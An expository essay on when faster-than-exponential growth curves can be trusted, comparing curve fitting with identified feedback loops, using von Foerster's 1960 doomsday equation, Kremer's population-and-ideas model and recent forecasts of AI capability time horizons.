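# When to trust a faster-than-exponential extrapolation: identified feedback loops and curves fitted on shape alone

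## Faster-than-exponential growth and the two grounds for extending it

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Money in an account at fixed interest grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals however large the sum becomes. World population grew super-exponentially for centuries, up to the 1960s, and world economic output did so over several thousand years. Both grew faster in percentage terms as they became larger. Researchers have reported similar acceleration in computing and in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

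Forecasters have often extended faster-than-exponential curves, and their forecasts soon reach extreme values because the curves keep steepening. They give two grounds for expecting a curve that has steepened for a long time to continue doing so. Some argue that the curve has fitted the data well so far, while others say they know what makes it steepen and can check that the cause is still at work.

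### The growth equation

Much of the literature starts from one equation. If y is the level of some quantity, then

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall speed, and B, the feedback exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level. With B = 0 the level has no effect and growth is exponential at rate s. With B = 1, doubling the level doubles the growth rate. With B = 0.5 the level must quadruple to do the same. For any B above 0, a quantity that starts at y0 follows the path

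y(t) = y0 × (1 − s × B × y0^B × t)^(−1/B)

The bracket begins at 1 and falls steadily. When it reaches zero, y is infinite, and that happens after

1 / (s × B × y0^B) years.

This is the curve's singularity date, and growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Since s × y0^B is the growth rate at the start, the formula is one divided by the product of B and that rate.

A quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year, compounded continuously, doubles every 35 years if its growth is exponential. If B = 1, it reaches infinity in 50 years, because the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into those 50 years. If B = 0.5, it reaches infinity in 100 years, and the first two doublings take about 29 and 21 years. A smaller positive B makes the date later but still finite, which is why the economist David Roodman, in the online discussion of the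 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, insisted that the important question about history is whether B exceeds 0 rather than whether it equals 1.

The predicted date depends on how the doubling time is defined. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration for AI software with B = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is how long doubling would take at a constant starting growth rate, the curve reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If it is how long the first doubling actually takes, the curve reaches infinity after 19 months.

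A rising growth rate is not enough to establish a singularity date. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level rather than with a power of it, the result is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself compounds. For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and that rate compounds at 2% a year, the quantity multiplies by about 5.6 after 50 years, by about 600 after 100 and by nearly 200 million after 150, but it is finite at every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve their successors, gives a simpler example. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is super-exponential, but if the pattern continues, it never reaches infinity.

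### Why a hyperbolic curve must fail before its date

No population or sum of money can become infinite, so the curve must eventually diverge from the actual values. When B = 1, this is easy to see by plotting 1/y instead of y, as Yakovenko (2025) does for world population in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The inverse falls in a straight line and crosses zero at the singularity date, after which the equation gives a negative number of people.

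Usually the failure must come much earlier, because feedback takes time to act. Suppose the 2% example with B = 1 describes a human population in which women give birth at an average age of 25. After 37.5 years, the population is only four times its starting size, but under the equation it must now grow by 8% a year. At that rate it would multiply more than sevenfold in a generation, which would take about 15 surviving children per woman. The length of a generation and a rough ceiling on family size therefore rule out the last dozen years of the curve, in which the population grows beyond four times its starting size.

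Forethought proves a general version of this by treating growth as a series of rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so the level stays finite however much each round adds. A singularity requires the rounds to shorten towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Forethought cites a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that doubles computing speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling must take at least a month, speed stays finite at every date. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on further research prevents a singularity and leaves something close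 to double-exponential growth.

A hyperbolic forecast can still be useful, but one has to judge how far along the curve to trust it. Exponential curves also fail eventually, and people use them successfully while they hold. Forethought points out that a hyperbola might hold only briefly and still cover an enormous range of levels, if the ceiling is high and the rounds are short. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette's view that a singularity in an equation signals a coming change of regime in the thing it describes. On that reading, something the model leaves out must take over before the date of the singularity.

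### Extending a curve because it fitted

Shape-based extrapolation, which some writers call phenomenological, extends a curve because it fitted past data, without a tested explanation of what produced those data. The best-known case is the 1960 fit by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, which had world population reaching infinity in November 2026. Roodman gives a more recent example, an early model of the US coronavirus epidemic from the institute IHME. IHME took a hump-shaped curve based on Wuhan and Italy, fitted the first part to American data and used the rest as its forecast, without modelling how the virus passed from person to person.

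The method takes little effort and does not require a correct understanding of the causes. It has also predicted fairly well in some fields where forecasters have checked their results. However, several curves usually fit the past data about equally well. The table below compares seven invented measurements, taken five years apart, with three curves. The exponential grows at 3% a year throughout. The stepped curve grows at 2.3% a year until year 15 and at 3.8% afterwards. The hyperbola from the earlier example has B = 1 and reaches infinity in year 50.

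| Year | Measured | Exponential | Steps | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 115 | 112 | 112 | 111 |
| 10 | 122 | 130 | 126 | 125 |
| 15 | 150 | 151 | 141 | 143 |
| 20 | 168 | 175 | 171 | 167 |
| 25 | 208 | 203 | 206 | 200 |
| 30 | 243 | 236 | 250 | 250 |
| **Average error** | | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| **Forecast, year 40** | | 319 | 365 | 500 |
| **Forecast, year 45** | | 370 | 442 | 1,000 |
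| **Forecast, year 50** | | 430 | 534 | infinite |

If the measurements are accurate to within about 5%, nobody could choose among these curves by their average error. The stepped curve also has no single forecast. If another step of the same proportion came at year 30, the value at year 45 would be about 640 rather than 442, and the data contain no evidence about whether that step will come.

The pattern of a curve's errors matters as well as their size. In the discussion of the essay on economic history, Roodman points out that when a curve has the wrong structure, its errors tend to come in runs. The exponential in the table is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which hints at acceleration. But with only seven points the hint is weak, and it doesn't help distinguish the steps from the hyperbola. Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to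 tell steady growth from accelerating growth. With B = 0.39 and improvements of 10% each, their formula gives roughly 29 successive improvements for an error rate of 5% either way, by which time the level has risen about sixteenfold. Unlike a real observer, the ideal one sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance how large the acceleration would be.

The same trouble arises with real data. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted world output since two million BC with a sum of four exponentials, for an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola missed by 10% and went to infinity in 2004. The closer fit is not decisive evidence for the steps, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a level and a rate for each, while a simple hyperbola has three. One participant in the discussion of the economic-history essay argued that any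 particular set of exponentials should therefore start with a lower probability, since so many other sets were possible. The size of this penalty is a matter of judgement, and another participant thought knowledge of similar systems could easily outweigh it.

In AI, the rival curves look only a few years ahead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fitted a hyperbola to these estimates, by analogy with condensed matter physics. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than*, refitted the data and found the hyperbola the poorer match. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures. The most thorough comparison,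 *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tried four shapes on results that included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that they fitted about equally well. The exponential version gave an average date of July 2032 for AI to manage tasks that take a human 125 years, and an accelerating version gave December 2029, while the S-curve almost never reached that level. The analysis also tried a curve with a singularity date, but the data barely shifted the range of dates assumed at the outset, so they carried almost no information about that date.

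More data of the same kind will only partly narrow the choice of curve, because whether a curve has a singularity depends on how growth behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. Forethought concludes that measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

### Extending a curve because of an identified loop

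Mechanism-based extrapolation extends a curve because an identified loop produces it and someone has checked that each causal link in the loop, such as "more income leads to more people", still holds. The most studied example is Michael Kremer's 1993 model, in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people.

Roodman uses arithmetic to show how a feedback loop accelerates growth. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Output goes back into every input, so each input grows by as many units as the economy has just produced. After one generation, all the inputs are at 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation, every input rises by 4, to 6, and output is 6 × 6 = 36. The generation after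 that produces 42 × 42 = 1,764, so output has multiplied by 4, then 9, then 49.

If output flows into labour, capital and skills as before but technology stays at 1, output runs 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. The faster-than-exponential growth came from the step in which output improves technology.

Identifying the feedback loop gives a forecaster information that a fitted curve cannot. Each link in the loop can be measured separately: how much of its output a society spends on research, how much technology improves for a given research effort, and whether richer societies raise more children. The loop also has a condition under which acceleration ends, and a forecaster can watch for it before the curve of the total bends. The time the loop takes to go round also limits how steep the curve can get, as the example of the 25-year generation showed.

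Having a theory is weaker grounds for extending a curve than having checked that theory. Roodman defends the hyperbola he fitted to world output against the charge of naive curve fitting by arguing that it is a special case of standard economic growth models, extended so that investment improves technology. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the curve arbitrary, but it does not make the forecast mechanism-based in the sense used here, because the links in the standard model may have held for most of history and no longer hold now. Roodman allows that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future.

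A sound mechanism also does not guarantee a precise forecast. Suppose every link in the feedback loop holds, growth is now 2% a year, and measurements put B between 0 and 0.2. At the upper end the singularity is 250 years away, and at the lower end there is none. When B is close to 0, the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, small measurement errors can greatly change the forecast date or determine whether there is a singularity at all.

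### Arguing from an end point

Some forecasts of AI progress are based on an assumed endpoint rather than a fitted curve or a feedback loop. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* sets out this reasoning in order to criticise it. The argument is that a superintelligent system could complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so time horizons must at some stage grow faster than exponentially if superintelligence is ever to arrive.

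The essay objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. The premises are equally consistent with superintelligence not arriving on the present path. Superintelligence also does not clearly imply an infinite horizon, since a horizon of a thousand or a million years might be enough.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* examines the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. It finds that this reasoning underlies the model's most important parameter, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At 0.92, with a constant pace of work, each doubling would take 92% as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into 12.5 times the length of the first. At 1, growth is exponential. Changing the parameter from 0.92 to 1 moved the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034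 to some time after 2045.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that the end point exists. AI may fail at long tasks because errors accumulate over many steps, not because any one step is too hard. A system that makes one fatal error per thousand steps will complete about half of all tasks that run to 690 steps. Lower error rates lengthen the horizon, but it stays finite as long as the error rate is above zero. The author expects growth to accelerate at some stage if difficulty is the bottleneck and to remain exponential if accumulated error is, but could not tell which it was. Even if the end point exists, that does not show when growth will accelerate, because a curve that must be infinite by some unspecified year can remain exponential for decades first.

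## The 1960 doomsday equation for world population

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

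"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" begins with the ordinary rule for exponential growth, in which births minus deaths are a fixed proportion of the population. Population biologists usually let that proportion fall as numbers rise, because crowding increases competition for food and helps predators. The population then follows an S-curve and levels off. Such curves had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

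Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people might differ from flies because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate well compete with one another for whatever there is. People can form coalitions, and if the coalitions grow wide enough, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better protected against hazards and would live better, so its growth rate would rise with its size. The authors made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k a constant to be found from data. This is the growth equation with B = 1/k, and its solution is

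N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t is the year, t0 the singularity date and K a constant that sets the scale. The authors named t0 "doomsday".

### The fit

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958. They came from encyclopedias, almanacs, demographic studies and the yearbooks of international bodies, and the authors threw out any that looked like copies of another. Fitting the curve by least squares gave

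N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date and 0.009 on the exponent. The typical gap between curve and estimate was 7%. An exponent of 0.99 makes B about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. On such a curve the next doubling always takes about half the time left before the singularity date. In 1960 that meant about 34 years.

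Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot also argued that the date was stable. They wrote that Charlemagne, using the equation and the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If the predictions were made in 800, 1600 and 1810, those errors are roughly 24%, 26% and 14% of the time then remaining. The estimates converge on one date, which is some reason to think that the curve describes the whole record and not only its most recent part.

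Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot measured the errors in the hypothetical earlier forecasts, such as Charlemagne's, against the date from their own fit, so the comparison doesn't show that the equation predicts real events. Charlemagne would also have needed to pick this equation out of all the possible ones, and they picked it with eleven more centuries of data. Their margin of 5.5 years also assumes the equation is right, since it allows only for scatter in the estimates. They added that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, but that percentage depends on counting years from the birth of Christ. Over the same extrapolation, the population goes from under three billion to infinity.

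### A cause proposed and set aside

Von Foerster and colleagues presented the fit as a check on whether the coalition hypothesis had any merit, but it tested only one part of the hypothesis, that growth speeds up as population rises. They did not measure communication or cooperation, or compare populations that had more of either with populations that had less. Any other process that ties the growth rate to population size would have produced the same curve. Michael Kremer later attributed the same regularity to the number of people available to have ideas.

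The fitted exponent was also awkward for the hypothesis. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had tentatively assumed that the growth rate depended only weakly on population, but in their fit it was proportional to population. In an exercise for mathematics students, Smith and Moore point to this assumption and ask whether the fitted exponent was small.

The paper said that even without the hypothesis behind it, the equation seemed to serve as an "adequate empirical formula" for most of the data. So although the paper offered a cause, its forecast rested on the shape of the curve. Its argument about the future was a simple induction. Technology had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, and the paper concluded "with considerable confidence" that this would continue for at least three more.

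Run backwards, the formula gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago and puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers in 1960 put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" explains that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. The paper therefore named a condition on which the curve depended and used it to excuse a bad result in the remote past, but it proposed no measurement that would show whether the condition still held in 1960 or was about to stop holding.

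### How seriously the authors meant it

The last page of the paper is about stopping population growth with a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. The authors thought the choice of level mattered less than finding a way to hold it constant. Since nobody was trying to shorten lives, the device would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed suggestions already in circulation, including legislation, heavy taxes on larger families, and space travel, though they regretted that the emigrants could have no re-entry permit.

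Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity, and was using the equation to draw attention to the danger of accelerating growth. The paper's subtitle also makes the prediction conditional, with population reaching infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

The exact day was a joke. The *New York Times* wrote in 1960 that von Foerster had searched the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to an October 2026 news report in *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). It was also his birthday. The second decimal place in 2026.87 represents less than four days, but the estimate could be off by more than five years. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University,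 made the same point to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers to find out what else he had meant by the equation. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) describes a man who had trained as a magician and did not like to reveal his tricks. In an early version of the 1960 paper's best-known line, humanity was going to "choke" to death; in the published version, our great-great-grandchildren are "squeezed". Von Foerster himself took a deadpan letter that *Science* was about to print seriously and wrote a withering answer, then learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his reply.

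MacEachern also asks what sort of population control the authors had in mind, since proposals at the time ranged from better contraception to licences for childbirth. A woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be solved if women could have only the children they wanted. He replied that he agreed completely. His reply shows his sympathies, but he wrote it after publication, so it doesn't establish what he intended by the paper.

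### The demographers' objections

Newspapers and magazines around the world reported the story, often without the condition. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) is a typical headline. By 1966 the date was circulating without the equation. In a Reuters report printed in New Zealand as The Press' *‘Doomsday’* (1966), a scientist named Robert White-Stevens gave the same day for "standing room only", with a world population of 50 billion, which the formula reaches in 2023.

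The equation annoyed demographers, and *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961. Umpleby collected these and the later exchanges in *Papers on World Population*. One objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. That is true, but it rules out very little of the curve, because the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in the middle of 2025, when the population would already have passed 100 billion. Generation length and family size set tighter limits, which rule out the curve from about 2014. None of these limits was a reason to expect the formula to fail in the 1990s.

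Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The authors replied that April with a letter titled *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. In demographers' usage, a projection works out what follows from stated assumptions, and a forecast says what the forecaster expects to happen. As a projection, the doomsday paper's claim is close to arithmetic, because a population that keeps to its curve does go to infinity in about 2026. A forecast also needs a reason to expect the population to keep to the curve, and the authors had only the length of the past record and a hypothesis they had not tested.

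### The formula against the count

Dorn's own prediction did badly. The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions, and gives the average yearly growth since the previous row. The rows for 1974 and 2022 mark when the world reached four and eight billion people, according to *News just in* (Hart, 2026).

| Year | Formula | Actual | Formula's error | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
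|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −12% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −5% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +56% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 | +370% | 10.8% | 1.1% |

For more than thirty years the formula's estimates stayed within about 12% of the actual population, and for most of that time they were too low. James Serrin found in 1975 that the population was higher than the formula predicted, and Stuart Umpleby reported in 1987 that it still was, both in *Science*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still puts it higher in 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday date. The population fell below the formula's prediction at roughly that point. MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

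These checks all compared population totals, and the formula fits the growth columns much less well. Between 1974 and 1990, the population grew more slowly than it had in the years before, while the formula required it to grow faster. The acceleration had therefore ended well before Umpleby's check. This did not show in the totals because the population was already ahead of the formula by the early 1970s, and it took about twenty years of slower growth to erase the difference. A forecaster checking the hyperbola in 1987 would have learned more from the growth rate than from the total population.

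The science writer Avi Blizovsky says in *יום הדין שלא הגיע* (2026) that the equation beat most demographers for decades. That is believable for totals up to about 1990, but assuming a constant growth rate soon gave better forecasts. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, noted that the world was passing four billion people and would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the current rate of increase. Holding that rate fixed from 1976 gives 6.1 billion for 2000, which is correct, and about 9 billion for 2022, which is one billion too many. A hyperbola with B = 1, started from the same population and growth rate, gives 7 billion for 2000 and 22 billion for 2022. Both methods extrapolate from shape, and the totals available in 1976 gave a forecaster no reason to prefer the constant rate.

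By the late 1990s demographers were predicting that the world's population, then 5.8 billion, would probably never double again. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reported this forecast in its coverage of a new study by Wolfgang Lutz of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The formula could not produce that outcome, since it had the population doubling within about fifteen years.

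### The day itself

The world population was about 8.3 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to a UN figure cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula reaches that level in 2004. By 2026, the public worry was falling birth rates. Hart points out that the population took 48 years to double from two to four billion, and another 48 to double from four to eight billion. The formula allows only 23 years for the second doubling.

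Women had about five children each on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now. Births per thousand people have halved, from 32 to 16, which Hart notes is exactly the cut the paper called for. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is right about the equation, which has no term for that choice, but unfair to the paper, whose last page is almost entirely about it. Von Foerster and his coauthors seem not to have expected birth rates to fall so far without a worldwide control mechanism.

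*Science* marked the anniversary with a reflection by the economist Javier Birchenall, who called the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". This advice is hard to apply beforehand. The circumstances had lasted for nearly two thousand years in the data used to fit the equation, and a forecaster looking only at the curve in 1960 could not have told that they were exceptional. The forecaster would have needed separate evidence on births and deaths and on what was changing them.

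Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Luis Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and he reads it as a cybernetic argument that complex systems adapt and regulate themselves, so induction from their past will fail to predict their future. He recalls that von Foerster also wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. The passage on the peoplo-stat supports his account of that wish, but the argument against induction is harder to find in the 1960 text, where von Foerster and his coauthors extend a hundred generations of experience to three more and profess confidence in the result. They may have been joking there too, and MacEachern, who has read the correspondence, does not claim to know for certain.

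## Kremer's model of population and ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer started from a cause and derived the growth equation from it, whereas von Foerster and his co-authors had fitted a curve and guessed at its cause. Kremer assumed that more people have more ideas and that better technology allows more people to live. From these assumptions he derived that the percentage growth rate of a population is proportional to its size, which is the 1960 equation with B rounded to 1. The fuller form of his model also includes a reason for the acceleration to stop.

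### More people, more ideas

Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, and it costs the same to invent whether a hundred of them use it or a million. Economists call such goods nonrival. An ox is rival, because while it pulls one farmer's plough, other farmers have to wait. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1989) treated nonrivalry as part of what distinguishes technology from ordinary inputs to production. Elsewhere, Romer gives the examples of a chip design and a metallurgical formula, which are expensive to produce the first time and free after that.

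If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, ten times as many people will make ten times as many inventions. Each person can use every invention, whereas ten times as many people may raise ten times as many oxen and still have no more oxen each. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger population produces more inventions for everyone to use, but according to Kremer, economists typically dismissed this implication as contrary to the evidence.

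Kremer thought other economists had too quickly dismissed the idea that larger populations produce faster technological progress, because it does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but Belgians could use the inventions of at least as many people as Zairians could. The relevant population is everyone whose ideas eventually reach a country, however slowly, and over thousands of years that includes most of the world.

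The argument that a larger population produces more ideas is much older than the growth models. Julian Simon (1980), in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, traced it to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one ingenious and curious man was more likely to be found among four million people than among four hundred. The economist Simon Kuznets revived it in a conference paper published in 1960. The demographer Ansley Coale (1960), in *Introduction to "Demographic and Economic Change in Developed Countries"*, summarised the argument as saying that if geniuses are a fixed proportion of the population, a larger population should contain more of them. He doubted it because classical Greece, Renaissance Italy and the Budapest of the 1920s and 1930s had produced extraordinary bursts of thought from small numbers of people. Simon printed a later letter in which Coale added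 that Renaissance Florence had been no bigger than Trenton, New Jersey.

In Kremer's model, the number of inventions per person can vary greatly with economic and political institutions, and the effect of population size shows only over periods long enough for those variations to average out. Florence is therefore consistent with the model, although it is a good objection to the claim that a city's inventiveness depends on its own size, which Kremer did not make. The same variations make the model a poor guide to any one country over a few decades.

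Another concern is that some of the extra people will have ideas that somebody else has already had. Simon built a model of individual inventors to see how much this duplication matters. In his model, each new idea can combine with all the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of people looking for them. An additional person then adds more than a proportional share of new ideas, until duplication becomes negligible and returns become proportional. Simon chose the assumptions because they seemed reasonable, and did not measure them.

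### Better technology, more people

The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a fixed level, ȳ, and shrinks when it is below. This level can be higher than physical subsistence requires. Any extra income from better technology eventually supports more people at the old standard of living.

To find how many more people, Kremer wrote total output as

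Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so crowding more workers onto the same land adds less and less output. His numerical examples use α = 2/3, which makes land's share of output one third. Kremer thought this generous to land, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work other than farming.

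The amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Income per person is then A / p^(1−α). With α = 2/3, eight times as many people produce only four times as much, and each has half the income. If technology doubles as well, income per person returns to where it began. A doubling of technology therefore supports eight times as many people. In general, population settles at

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

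and its growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α, or three times the growth rate of technology in this example.

Kremer then needed an equation for technology. If each person contributes g to its growth rate, whatever the size of the population, then

growth rate of A = g × p

and combining the two results gives

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α)

This is the growth equation with B = 1 and s = g/(1−α). If technology improves by 0.1% a year when the population is 100 million, the population grows by 0.3% a year. At 200 million, technology improves by 0.2% a year and the population grows by 0.6%. The first doubling takes 167 years and the second takes 83, and the population in the equation becomes infinite after 333 years. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, the population would grow exponentially.

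The demographer Ronald Lee had combined similar ideas in 1988, as Kremer acknowledged. Lee took his account of invention from Ester Boserup, who had argued in 1965 that people adopt new technology when their numbers outgrow what the old technology can feed. Kremer instead attributed progress to the number of people. The two explanations are hard to tell apart while income stays at ȳ, because crowding and population rise together. Kremer objected that if need drives invention, people should put less effort into it as they become richer, but over most of history incomes and the pace of technological change had risen together.

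### What could break the loop

The derivation depends on four causal links, each of which could fail separately.

| Link | Assumption in the simple model | What would cut or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| More people make more inventions | Everyone has the same chance of inventing | Duplicated effort, or fewer people in a position to invent |
| Inventions raise the general level of technology | Ideas spread, and each adds a similar percentage | Isolation, or inventions becoming harder to find |
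| Better technology raises output per person | Output rises in proportion to technology | Exhausted natural resources, or a limit to what technology can do |
| Higher income leads to more people | Population rises until income is back at ȳ | Richer people having fewer children |

Kremer left exhaustible resources and any final limit on technology out of the model, and said so.

Collins et al. (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, point out that in Kremer's model a shock that shrinks the population, such as a change of climate, returns both growth and invention to the pace they had when the population was last that small. A population that suffers such shocks often enough may never become large. They add natural selection to the loop. A larger population produces more mutations, including some that make people more inventive, so the population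 recovers faster from each successive shock. In their model, further evolution contributes almost nothing to the acceleration once the population explodes.

Poverty might weaken the link from population to ideas. Romer had concluded that a large population is not enough to generate growth, and Kremer cited India and China as poor, populous countries with low research productivity. Kremer therefore let g, each person's chance of inventing something, rise with income. More people on the same land are poorer, and poorer people invent less, so population growth might reduce the total number of inventions. With α = 2/3, that happens only if g rises faster than the cube of income. In a version with capital, where land's share of output is a tenth, g would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income.

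Over long periods, the difficulty disappears from the model. Population rises because technology has already improved, so income stays the same, and so does inventiveness per person, which depends on income. But a country that encouraged births could still have more people and fewer inventions than its neighbours.

### If ideas become harder to find

The simple model assumes that technology helps invention exactly as much as it helps farming, so that each person adds a constant percentage to A. The economist Charles Jones had objected in 1992 that this was arbitrary. It also implied that productivity growth should have risen with population after the Second World War, and it had not. Jones proposed a more general idea production function, which Kremer adopted:

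dA/dt = g × p^ψ × A^φ

The exponent ψ describes how research progress depends on the number of people. If ψ = 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. Duplicated work pushes ψ below 1, while specialisation and contact with other inventors push it above 1. Kuznets used these last two effects to explain why innovation concentrates in cities.

The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the next advance. With φ = 1, each person adds a constant percentage to technology, as in the simple model. With φ = 0, each person adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology accumulates. If φ is negative, the amount itself shrinks as technology accumulates.

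Substituting the Malthusian relation between A and p makes the growth rate of population proportional to

p^(ψ − (1−α)(1−φ))

so that B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). The simple model, with both exponents at 1, gives B = 1. With φ = 0 and the other values unchanged, B is 2/3, and growth is still hyperbolic. If land's share is only a tenth, B is 0.9, which would be difficult to distinguish from 1 in historical data.

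The feedback loop can survive even if ideas become much harder to find, because technology has such a large effect on population. With α = 2/3 and ψ = 1, B stays above zero for any φ above −2. At φ = −2, each doubling of technology cuts the percentage that one person adds to technology to an eighth but supports eight times as many people, so the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

Historical population data can reveal B, but many pairs of ψ and φ give the same B. Kremer separated them with a second equation from the modern period, when population no longer followed technology in the Malthusian way. Dividing the idea production function by A gives

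growth rate of A = g × p^ψ / A^(1−φ)

which can be constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology must therefore grow at ψ × n / (1−φ). Kremer took 2% a year for the growth of total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, and 1% for population growth in the economies that did most of the research. That makes ψ equal to 2 × (1−φ). The historical record supplied B = 1, so with α = 2/3 the other equation was

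ψ − (1/3)(1−φ) = 1

Substituting for ψ gives (5/3)(1 − φ) = 1, so 1 − φ = 3/5, φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5. With these values, existing technology helps new research, but by less than the simple model assumed, and doubling the number of people more than doubles the progress they make.

The values are rough. If productivity had grown by 1% a year instead of 2%, the same equations would give φ = −1/2 and ψ = 3/2, which would mean that existing technology hinders further research. The modern equation also uses population growth as a proxy for growth in research effort, which is wrong if the share of people doing research was rising.

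Kremer was more confident that φ cannot exceed 1. He needed this result to rule out a rival explanation of the same history, in which people contribute nothing to technology. If ψ = 0 and φ = 4, technology improves by itself at an accelerating pace, population grows with it, and B again equals 1 when α = 2/3. But with φ = 4, doubling the level of technology multiplies its growth rate by eight. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, and its growth rate had not risen anything like eightfold.

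The argument extends to any φ above 1, because the growth rate of technology would then rise by increasing amounts even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, so it should have risen by more than another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth, but it did not. With B close to 1 and φ no higher than 1, ψ must be about 1 or more, so progress has to rise at least in proportion to population.

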